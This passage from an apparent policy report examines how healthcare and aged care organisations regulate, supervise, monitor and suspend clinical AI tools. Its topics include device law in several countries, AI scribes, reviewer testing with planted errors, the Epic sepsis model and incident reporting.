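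Many organisations do not follow the current versions. Researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 supplied data on 14,747 uses of digital health tools. About 70 per cent had no documented safety assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. The BMJ Group reports that organisations had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer. Each organisation used about 83 tools, which leaves the officer less than three working days a year for each tool. The study excluded adult social care, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, so it does not show how care homes compare. A small home would struggle to employ a safety officer and might have to share one with others.

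### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) as guidance for organisations that use AI. They state that it is not meant to direct how companies develop tools or to validate that the tools work. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, organisations should test a tool on the population they serve and train staff for their particular roles. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. Digital Health Insights (2025) reported that the two bodies planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification during 2025 and 2026.

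The guidance did not settle who is responsible for mistakes. In May 2026 the American Nurses Association (2026) published the conclusions of a meeting of nursing leaders, who listed unclear accountability and liability among the main risks of AI and also saw a lack of governance designed for nursing. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, recommends that buyers study how people will actually work with a tool, according to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). For alert software, that would mean watching a night shift before the home signs a contract.

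### When a nurse follows a wrong alert or rejects a right one

Suppose a care home's software warns that a resident may have a serious infection. The nurse sends him to hospital without examining him, and he falls there and breaks his hip. A loose sensor had caused the alert. The nurse is responsible for not examining him, since a minute at the bedside would probably have revealed the fault. The home is responsible for any failure to warn staff about loose sensors. If its policy told nurses to transfer residents as soon as an alert sounded, much of the responsibility belongs to the managers who wrote it. If the nurse had examined him and found him feverish and confused, the transfer would have been reasonable even if he had no infection.

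Now suppose the alert is right. The nurse finds the man drinking tea with a normal temperature. She records this, decides not to send him to hospital and checks him again two hours later. By morning he has sepsis. Older people can have a serious infection without a fever, so an investigator should ask whether she looked for other signs, such as fast breathing or new confusion. If she looked and found none, she may have made a competent decision that turned out badly.

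The case would be different if the nurse had dismissed the alert without leaving her desk because the previous thirty were false. She would have ignored the commission's advice to review alerts, and might have to explain herself to the nursing board. But the home let thirty false alerts accumulate without changing the settings or giving her help. Anyone in her position would have started to ignore them, and the managers should have expected that.

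Several bodies may examine the same event. The nursing board considers the nurse's conduct, the aged care regulator considers the provider's, and an injured resident who sues for negligence will usually sue the employer. A failure by either the nurse or the provider therefore does not clear the other.

After someone has been harmed, a rejected alert looks much worse on the record than a followed one, because the investigator can see that the software was right and the nurse overruled it. A nurse who understands this may protect herself by following alerts she doubts, and the home then loses the judgment it was relying on. Managers can reduce this pressure by asking what a competent nurse would have done with the same information, whether the nurse followed the alert or rejected it. They should also review harm from alerts that staff wrongly followed, which otherwise attracts less attention.

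### Responsibility for a tool the clinician did not choose

Critics object that this leaves the blame with someone who did not choose the software and cannot inspect it. Ahpra expects practitioners to review at least the product information, including how the maker trained and tested the tool, and the commission tells clinicians to ask the developer about its data. A nurse on a busy ward is unlikely to do either. The commission accepts that clinicians mostly cannot judge whether a company's overseas data storage meets Australian privacy standards, and judging a model's training data is surely no easier. It also advises clinicians who find the evidence unsatisfactory to reconsider using the tool in consultation with the organisation, but a nurse cannot switch off an alarm system that covers the whole building.

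Moving all responsibility to the organisation would also be a problem, because only the person at the bedside can see when a patient's condition does not match what is on the screen. Clinicians already rely on equipment they cannot inspect. If a blood glucose meter gives a false reading, the hospital is responsible for how it bought and maintained the meter, and the manufacturer is responsible for any defect. The nurse is responsible if she does nothing when the meter shows a normal result but the patient is sweating and confused.

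Comparing alert software to a glucose meter works only if the organisation knows as much about the software's accuracy as it does about the meter's. Hospitals routinely check glucose meters against samples with known values. A nurse who receives a deterioration alert may not know whether one in two such alerts is correct or one in fifty, and telling her to "apply judgment" does not help her decide how much weight to give it. An aged care home should tell its nurses how often alerts there have been right, and for which residents they tend to be wrong.

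The objection is therefore convincing about choosing and testing the tool, but much less so about examining the patient. Under the Aged Care Act, parties that share a duty must each meet it to the extent that they can influence and control the matter, even if an agreement claims to remove that control. The rule does not cover a nurse or a software company that has no such duty, but a care home could adopt it in its own policy to divide responsibility. The nurse would answer for her examination and her notes, the clinical manager for training and alert settings, and the board for buying the software and paying for enough staff. A home that signed a contract preventing it from learning the tool's error rate could not use that ignorance as a defence.

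### Who can oversee alerts at night

A hospital nurse who doubts an alert can usually ask a doctor in the building, but an aged care home at night may have only one nurse and a few care workers, with a doctor who visits once a week. An alert system in South Australia has already proved badly suited to this kind of setting.

From March 2021 to March 2022, SA Health tested AI cameras at two residential sites, one of them a specialist mental health service. The system was supposed to detect falls, screams and calls for help. According to Crikey (2022), people at an off-site monitoring centre telephoned staff when it detected something. The health minister's answer to the Parliament of South Australia (2022) reported about 12,000 alerts that staff could not verify as real events. By the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and they missed at least one real fall.

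That is an average of 16 false alerts a day at each site. If each took five minutes to check, staff would have spent 80 minutes a day on them. The true daily load was probably higher, because four months of calibration shortened the active trial. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that the evaluators found no evidence that the cameras made care better or worse. The monitoring centre added another human to the process, but its staff could not go to the resident, so they passed the work on to people who had no time for it.

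Section 175 of the Aged Care Act requires a residential home to have at least one registered nurse on site and on duty at all times, unless the home has an exemption. An exemption can last up to 12 months, and the government may renew it. The nurse on duty is the obvious person to oversee clinical alerts, but she may be responsible for eighty residents, and an agency nurse may never have met them or used the software before.

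A care worker can often reach the resident sooner than a nurse can and may know him better. She can see whether he is on the floor and may notice that he is drowsier than usual, but she is not qualified to rule out a chest infection. The home could therefore let her close a fall alert once she has seen that he is safe, and escalate any alert that worries her. Only a nurse would be allowed to dismiss a warning of illness, after examining him. A change of medicine would still need a prescriber, normally by telephone outside normal hours, so the home and its visiting doctor should agree beforehand which alerts justify a call.

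The home also needs a rule for when the nurse is busy. If the nurse has not responded within, for example, ten minutes, the alert could go to an on-call nurse, who could speak to the care worker by video. If the resident is struggling to breathe or cannot be woken, the care worker should call an ambulance without waiting for permission. This will send some people to hospital unnecessarily, which can be frightening and disorienting for someone with dementia, but care workers should not have to decide alone that a very ill resident can wait.

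Before relying on the software, the home can run it for a few weeks without sending the alerts to staff and count how many would have sounded each night. Ten alerts that each need a 15-minute examination would add two and a half hours to the nurse's existing work. If she does not have that time, the home has to roster a second nurse, leave the software off at night and keep up its normal rounds, or raise the alert threshold and accept that it will miss more illness.

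## What medical device law asks of makers and care organisations

The care home's alert software would count as a medical device in most countries because it reads vital signs and warns of serious illness. Its maker would therefore need evidence that it is safe and works as claimed. Device law does not require such evidence for the algorithm that sets Australians' home care funding, because the law applies according to a product's intended use, which is the purpose its maker states for it.

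### How software becomes a medical device

British law treats software as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, looks for that intention in the product's labels, instructions and advertising (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). Software does not become a device just because it uses AI or because doctors use it at work. A digital copy of a medical textbook is not a device, even though it may help someone reach a diagnosis.

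Two AI scribes could therefore run identical code and have different legal status. If both only summarise appointments, but one company advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", that company is selling a medical device. The MHRA does not accept a "not for diagnosis" disclaimer on a label if the maker claims or implies a medical purpose elsewhere.

The clinician's role also affects how device law treats software, but how much depends on the country. In the United States, decision support software can fall outside device law because a clinician can check its reasoning. Australia treats such software as a device but may exempt it from registration. In Britain and the EU, software that suggests diagnoses is generally a device even if a doctor reviews every suggestion.

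### The American test for software a clinician can check

Congress removed some decision support software from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices in the United States, revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. According to FDA (2026), software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
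2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to her, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that its makers tell clinicians which patients it is for, what information it used, and how it was built and tested. The software should also show clinicians what is missing or unusual in their patient's data.

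The guidance illustrates this with two programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments. The first ranks cancer drugs, gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies best match her patient, so it is not a device. The second ranks treatments for depression without providing the full reports or identifying the closest studies, so it is a device, even though the doctor chooses the treatment in both cases.

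FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, partly because people in a hurry have less time to check automated advice and rely on it more. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings and alerts staff to deterioration is therefore a device. Software that makes recommendations to care workers who are not licensed, registered or certified is also a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to health professionals.

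The January revision mainly relaxed the third criterion. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* explains that under the 2022 version, software outside device law could offer a list of treatments but could not recommend just one. FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also dropped a statement that risk scores could not qualify, and would not enforce the rules against a tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A tool that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would still face full regulation.

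These products remain devices in law, and FDA could start enforcing the rules again without asking Congress. FDA also moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, according to National Law Review, and deleted a leftover reference on 29 January. The change does little for makers of urgent alerts, because their products still fail the fourth criterion and cannot benefit from the new leniency. Mondaq describes the revision as more hands-off, which is a fair description for routine advice but much less so for alarms.

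The fourth criterion is weak because it depends on whether a clinician could check the software, not on whether clinicians catch its mistakes. FDA says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, being able to check a chatbot's sources did not reliably protect physicians from its errors. A maker can therefore avoid regulatory review by relying on human checks that nobody has tested. It would be reasonable to ask for a trial with planted errors in exchange.

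### Australia's exemption leaves out AI

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not regulate "excluded" software, but "exempt" software is still a medical device, even though it does not have to be on the national register. TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation* describes an exempt program that calculates a published sore throat score from the patient's age, fever, cough and swelling, then lists treatment options. Its maker must still meet the safety and performance principles for devices, and its supplier must notify TGA and report adverse events.

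Exempt software may not replace a health professional's judgment. The TGA takes this to rule out any software that uses AI or a proprietary method to generate recommendations, because the clinician cannot follow the logic. The FDA accepts AI if the maker explains it well enough in plain language. The Australian approach seems safer, since a doctor may know how a model performed in testing but not why it recommended a drug for a particular patient. But it also requires registration for some fairly harmless AI tools, which small companies may find hard to afford.

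TGA's documents on the exemption differ slightly. The guidance lists three criteria and gives suppliers 30 working days to notify the regulator. The notification form, TGA's *Clinical decision support software exemption*, lists five criteria and allows 20 days, so a cautious supplier would follow the form. One criterion on the form requires the software to display its guidelines, calculations or logic so that a health professional can readily verify a recommendation while using the software.

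A government review, the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found the existing legislation largely appropriate for AI. It also reports feedback that some users checked results less carefully after a brief trial, and that people frequently used products for tasks beyond their original scope. Both problems arise after the maker has tested and sold the product, when only the care organisation can see how staff use it.

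### European device law and the AI Act

The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that a clinician can check. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about prescribing software, the Court of Justice held that a function using a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device, even if a doctor writes the prescription. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction warnings among its examples of software that can fall outside device law.

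Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, depending on how seriously a wrong decision could harm the patient. An independent body must assess it before sale. If the software uses AI, this requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act, which adds human oversight duties once they begin to apply.

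In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where most of the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Makers would not have to prove similar things under two laws. But device law deals mainly with makers, so a hospital's duty to appoint and support competent overseers could disappear unless legislators put it elsewhere.

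### A scribe that begins to suggest diagnoses

Suppose a clinic buys a scribe that only transcribes, and updates gradually add other functions. The table shows its likely status at each step.

| What the scribe does | Great Britain | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the appointment | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises it and adds nothing | Not a device, unless the maker claims a medical purpose | Not a device, unless the maker claims a medical purpose | Normally not a device |
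| Suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned | Device, usually class IIa | Device, normally on the register | Depends on the four criteria |
| Orders tests without a doctor's review | Device | Device | Device |

As long as an AI scribe only transcribes, device law does not require its maker to prove anything to the device regulator or to supply instructions on human review. The clinic must find out for itself whether the scribe accurately transcribes strong accents and similar drug names. NHS England and the MHRA told health service boards in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for care.

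Summarising is riskier, because the software selects what to leave out. If a woman who has come about her knee mentions that she gets breathless on the stairs, the remark will probably be in the transcript, but the summary may omit it. The MHRA nevertheless treats a plain summary as administrative work, so the maker still doesn't have to give the regulator any evidence about omissions. The clinic has to compare a sample of summaries with the conversations, and tell doctors to look for missing symptoms as well as false ones.

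The Royal College of Physicians objects that AI scribes already make judgments about what is clinically important, and it fears that doctors and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar objections from doctors and patient advocates, who say doctors have no training in assessing the accuracy of these products. Under earlier NHS rules, a supplier had to register its scribe as a class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the approved list.

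The college is right that a symptom missing from a summary is just as dangerous whatever the maker claims in its advertising. But class I registration was never strong evidence of accuracy, since makers declare their own products to be in that class, with no independent test. Dropping it only removes some of the makers' legal duties. Hospitals that want evidence about omissions would need either a stricter device class for summaries or a purchasing standard that requires makers to publish their error rates.

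The next update adds an "insights" button, which suggests that the woman's breathlessness may be due to heart failure. This makes the scribe a medical device in Britain, even if the screen displays a warning that insights do not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. If the maker intends doctors to rely on the suggestions when they choose treatment, the scribe is in class IIa and needs certification from an approved body. The maker has to show that the suggestions are accurate enough for the patient groups it specifies and that it has controlled the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.

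The scribe's instructions should state who may use the function, for which patients, and what the doctor needs to check. However, the MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and wants makers to change the design first. For example, the scribe could display the patient's words beside each suggestion. A general reminder to "check all outputs" would not make up for a design that hides the reason for a suggestion.

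In Australia the same update would normally require registration before supply. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* reports that the TGA examined 12 widely used scribes and found that eight had functions likely to make them devices. Two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. Makers had told the 2025 review that their scribes only summarised, but users reported that the scribes frequently proposed diagnoses and treatments. A clinic should therefore test the product in several mock appointments before accepting the maker's description.

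An American maker could try to keep the insights button outside device law by showing doctors the basis for each suggestion. This is hard with a language model, because its explanation may sound convincing without reflecting how it produced the suggestion. If the scribe analysed the sound of the woman's cough to diagnose bronchitis, it would be a device even if it showed doctors the basis for the diagnosis, because it would be processing a signal.

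After the scribe is certified as a medical device, the clinic still has to use it only for its stated purpose, train staff and notice when an update changes what it does. NHS England expects contracts to give buyers rights to manage such changes, including updates to the AI model. The clinic could use those rights to keep the insights button switched off until it has seen the certificate. If the scribe begins ordering tests by itself, telling staff to review its output will not protect a patient who has already had the test.

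### The British proposal to share responsibility

In September 2025, the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) drew on evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new AI models to start with a limited authorisation. Hospitals would use them under close supervision until the maker had shown that they were safe in practice.

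The commission also wants contracts to specify which risk controls the maker will provide and which the care organisation will operate. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's concern that frontline staff could otherwise carry "the full weight" of responsibility after a product goes into use. The commission would update the definition of a medical device and review makers' power to classify their own software as class I.

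Clearer contracts would help a large hospital trust, which has lawyers and can threaten to buy elsewhere. A care home with 40 beds will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It would gain more from a model contract, or from rules that fix the main duties regardless of the contract. The commission proposes a toolkit to help organisations judge whether they are ready for a product, but a small home that completes every checklist might still be unable to make the vendor disclose an error rate.

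### Decisions and uses that device law misses

Software that sets funding, schedules staff or processes insurance claims is usually not a medical device, because its purpose is administrative. The American Cures Act expressly excludes software for administrative support, such as billing and appointment scheduling. In Australia, the maker of the sore throat calculator must meet the safety principles for devices. The department that runs the home care algorithm apparently does not have to, although the algorithm's results can determine whether someone gets help to wash. Device regulators are not well placed to judge a funding formula, so another body would have to demand the missing evidence that the formula's funding levels keep people safe.

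The boundary is less clear for nH Predict, the prediction tool in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. Calling it a guide for families and care providers helps the company argue that it does not decide coverage, but also makes it sound more like clinical decision support than claims processing.

General chatbots can suggest diagnoses, but their makers usually present them as general assistants and tell users not to rely on them for medical advice. If the rest of the marketing is consistent with this, the chatbot is probably not a medical device. But a company cannot disguise a clinical product by labelling it "general information". Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* warns that Australian regulators may treat a symptom checker as a device if its documents and marketing show a clinical purpose. Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026) gives the example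 of a chatbot that applies clinical triage protocols to patients.

Australia has excluded mental health tools from medical device regulation. The TGA concluded in its review that this exclusion was inappropriate and recommended reconsidering it urgently, according to MinterEllison's *TGA publishes consultation findings*.

A care organisation can also create a medical use that the maker never intended. Suppose a home tells its nurses to photograph pressure sores and ask a general chatbot how serious they are. The TGA considers a phone app that classifies wound tissue with machine learning to be a device that needs registration, so its maker would need evidence to support it. The home is getting much the same service from the chatbot, which nobody has tested for the task.

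Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act has a similar rule for organisations that turn a general AI system into a high-risk one. A nurse who tries a general chatbot once to grade a wound probably does not make her employer a manufacturer. If a care home writes a procedure for all its nurses, with a prompt it designed for grading wounds, that looks much more like a new product. The home could then need a risk analysis and clinical evidence, which it is very unlikely to have.

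Australian law is harder to apply here. The TGA heard that clinicians may carry out manufacturing activities in their practice without realising that the legal term "manufacturer" covers them. It recommended reviewing the definitions, and whether the Act holds the right party responsible when the person who deployed an AI system did not know what the system had produced. RegASK's *Australia TGA Updates Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, from a company that sells regulatory information, reports that the maker of a registered device who detects use outside its approved purpose must restrict that use or apply to register it. The home's chatbot supplier may never learn about the pressure sores, so the manager who wrote the procedure is best placed to withdraw it.

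## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

The manager who wrote the pressure sore procedure can withdraw it only if she finds out it is failing. If nobody records what the chatbot tells the nurses and what they then do, she will probably find out from a complaint or an injury.

### What to record

For each result, a care organisation needs to record what the reviewer saw on the screen, the software version, the reviewer's decision and reason, and how long the reviewer had the case open. Later it should add what happened to the person receiving care, for results that reviewers accepted as well as those they overrode, because following up only the overrides will miss the errors that reviewers accepted.

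Outcomes are harder to interpret when the reviewer's response changes them. If a nurse dismisses an infection alert and the resident is well two days later, she was probably right. If she acts on the alert and the resident recovers after taking antibiotics, he may have had a serious infection or none at all. A doctor who reviews a sample of these cases without seeing the alerts can determine whether some of the residents had an infection.

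Outcomes can also take months to emerge, so researchers use measures that are available sooner. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, they checked after two weeks how many women the software would have called back for more tests. They aimed to keep that rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a statistical test for shifts in the output of radiology software that doesn't require the patients' true diagnoses. These methods can show that a tool has changed, but they may miss a consistent error that has been present since its first day in use.

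*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital or one group of patients. If assessors in nine regions override 2 per cent of results, and assessors in a tenth region of the same size override 22 per cent, the national rate is 4 per cent, which would not worry anyone. The tenth region may have clients for whom the formula works poorly, or a manager who encourages overrides, and someone has to read the assessors' reasons to find out which.

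### Why a low override rate proves little

An override rate near zero can mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers approve its results without properly checking them. The table shows four hypothetical services that each handle 1,000 cases, assuming that a justified override always leads to the right answer.

| Service | Errors by the tool | Errors corrected | Right results changed | Override rate | Errors left |
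|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 90 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100 |

A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell service A from B, or C from D. Setting a target for the override rate would make this worse, because if she told service B to override 5 per cent of results, its reviewers could comply by changing 40 correct ones.

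*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7 per cent of the diagnoses that a scoring system rated at 90 to 99 per cent confidence. The paper interprets this low rate as a sign of well-founded trust, which may be right, but clinicians who simply deferred to high confidence scores would produce the same rate. Published override rates are also scarce. Only four of the 50 studies in the review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* gave override rates for alerts, which ranged from 12 to 38 per cent.

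Time records can expose two-second approvals, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be making tea.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A more direct way to tell service A from service B is to give reviewers cases where the organisation already knows the software's result is wrong. These tests should be run in a training copy of the system, using fictional people or old cases with identifying details removed. A false alert in the live system could take a nurse away from a resident who needs her, and a false funding level could reach a real person's account.

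Most of the test cases should have correct results, so that reviewers are not unusually suspicious and the service can see how often they change a correct result to a wrong one. Reviewers will usually know they are being tested, so they will probably do better than in their ordinary work. Using the normal time limit and running the test during a normal shift can reduce this difference.

Suppose a service mixes 50 planted errors into 500 cases and its reviewers catch 30 of them, a catch rate of 60 per cent. With only 50 errors, luck has a large effect on this rate. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 46 to 72 per cent.

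The service's next step depends on the minimum catch rate it set before the test. If it needed reviewers to catch 80 per cent of errors, even the top of the interval is too low. The service should stop relying on review as its main safeguard, change the process and test again with new cases. If the minimum was 50 per cent, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends below 50, even though reviewers caught 60 per cent of the planted errors. With about 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the bottom of the interval would be just above 50.

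For a margin of *d* either side of a catch rate *p*, the number of planted errors needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*².

If *p* is 60 per cent, estimating it to within five percentage points requires about 370 errors. If a tenth of the cases contain errors and each case takes five minutes to review, the work would take more than 300 hours, compared with about 42 hours for the original test. A single care home could not spare that much time, but several homes that use the same software could share a set of cases and pool their results.

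The service should not use the pooled figure to judge individual reviewers. If five reviewers each saw ten of the planted errors and one caught six, the interval for that reviewer's detection rate would run from about 31 to 83 per cent. Differences between reviewers also make the interval for the whole service somewhat wider than the simple calculation suggests.

The kind of error reviewers catch matters as much as the number. If they caught 30 of 50 errors, they could have caught 28 of 30 obvious ones, such as a resident's age entered as 9, but only two of 20 subtle ones, such as a missing symptom. The service should report obvious and subtle errors separately and give more weight to the errors that would do the most harm.

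### What American hospitals check

The American Hospital Association's surveys provide the best national figures on predictive models, which estimate risks such as a fall or a return to hospital. According to the University of Minnesota, a study published in January 2025 used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65 per cent used such models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to make these checks.

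The next round shows some improvement. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive models checked at least some of them for accuracy, 74 per cent checked for bias and 79 per cent monitored models after introducing them. Fewer hospitals did so for most or all of their models, with 71 per cent checking for accuracy, 57 per cent checking for bias and 58 per cent monitoring after introduction. The earlier study's figures of 61 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias apparently also refer to most or all models, so they are best compared with the 71 and 57 per cent.

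*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but counted more hospitals as users of predictive models. It found that a third of users did none of the three checks on most of their models.

These answers may overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. About half of hospitals responded, usually through the person who knew most about their information technology, and 18 per cent of users did not know whether their hospital monitored its models. A hospital could also truthfully report monitoring even if someone only looked at a chart once a year.

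Hospitals have adopted generative AI much faster than they adopted predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77 per cent of hospitals in the 2025 survey round used it, mostly to draft notes from appointments. Their study doesn't cover local checks. The survey form, AHA (2025), added questions on whether hospitals had evaluated their generative tools, so the answers should eventually show whether checking has kept up with adoption. But neither set of questions covers the reviewers. A hospital could check every model for accuracy and bias without learning whether its nurses catch the remaining errors.

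### The Epic sepsis model

The history of one model shows why local checks matter. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. According to the NHLBI, an American government research institute, the model missed 1,709 of those (67 per cent), even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

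Epic had reported better results. One common measure is the chance that a model scores a patient with the condition higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies and got 0.65. In one of those studies, results at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

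In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using data on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. It scored higher than the old version at every site, from 0.82 to 0.92 on the same measure.

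The new model still needs local monitoring. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the Michigan hospital had to set its alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more sepsis than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even with the right setting for each hospital, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients developed sepsis.

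The 60 per cent figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version. Some may have found that it worked tolerably for their patients, but those that had never checked could not know whether it did.

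### Why incident reports miss the software

Routine monitoring will not catch every serious failure, so organisations also depend on staff to report incidents. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends counting near misses, failures to escalate and breakdowns in the handover between software and staff. Legal reporting schemes usually apply only after someone has been harmed, and each covers only some failures.

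Australian aged care providers must report eight kinds of incident under the Serious Incident Response Scheme, including neglect, unexpected death and a resident's unexplained absence. They have 24 hours to report the most serious and 30 days for the rest. The categories describe what happened to the person, and none is specific to software. If the alert software gives no warning and a resident dies of sepsis, the provider may have to report the death, but it could record only that staff recognised the illness late.

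American hospitals and nursing homes must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to it. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA's definition of a contribution explicitly includes user error, so a nursing home must still report when a nurse's mistake was involved. The rule does not cover software that the law does not class as a medical device, such as a digital scribe that only transcribes.

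Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the maker. Serious incidents include harm that a system causes indirectly and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the duty could cover a model that unlawfully gives disabled people too little care. For medical devices, the Act requires makers to report only breaches of rights, because device law already covers injuries. The reporting duty will have little effect in care organisations until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

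All these schemes depend on someone suspecting the software. Staff can describe a false alert, but they may not know when an alert should have sounded. The last person to act is easy to identify, while the evidence about the software may be in a log that the vendor holds and deletes after 30 days. Harm from a low funding level is even harder to trace to the software. If a woman falls while showering alone because she has too few hours of help, her provider will probably record the fall but not the lack of help.

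A care organisation can fix some of this by adding two questions to its incident form: did any software inform the person's care in the previous few days, and did it give a wrong result, or none, when staff needed one? Whoever receives the form should save the software's log and version number that day. The investigator can then compare what the software showed with what the nurse could see before deciding who or what was at fault. The organisation should ask the same questions about complaints, because the Ombudsman found that Australia's health department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

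### When to stop and who decides

If a system's performance gets worse, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* advises organisations to review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw it, depending on the risk. It is best to decide in advance how to respond to each problem, because a manager who has just paid for the software will be tempted to wait for more data. A care home with alert software might use the following triggers.

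| Trigger | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm or a near miss that the software may have caused | Nurse in charge | Stop relying on that function and save the log |
| Nobody is free to answer alerts | Nurse in charge | Return to manual rounds |
| An update nobody has tested | Clinical manager | Restore the old version or suspend the software |
| Alerts or overrides at one site move outside their usual range for two weeks | Clinical manager | Read the reasons, and suspend use at that site if they point to a fault |
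| The whole interval in a planted-error test is below the minimum | Clinical governance committee | Restrict the use or add a second reviewer |

The nurse in charge must be able to suspend the software at any hour without asking permission, and must know how to do it, for example by using a switch in the building or calling a telephone number that the vendor answers at night. Restarting it should take more authority, so that the person under most pressure to get it running does not decide alone. Chang and colleagues found that 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive models made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them. Sharing accountability can bring in useful expertise, but the software will probably stay on if several committees can recommend a suspension and none has the authority to order it.

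Stopping a system also has risks. A home that switches off a mediocre infection model also loses the model's correct alerts, so it needs enough staff for extra observations that night. Sometimes a narrower step is safer, such as switching off alerts only for residents whose sensors are faulty.

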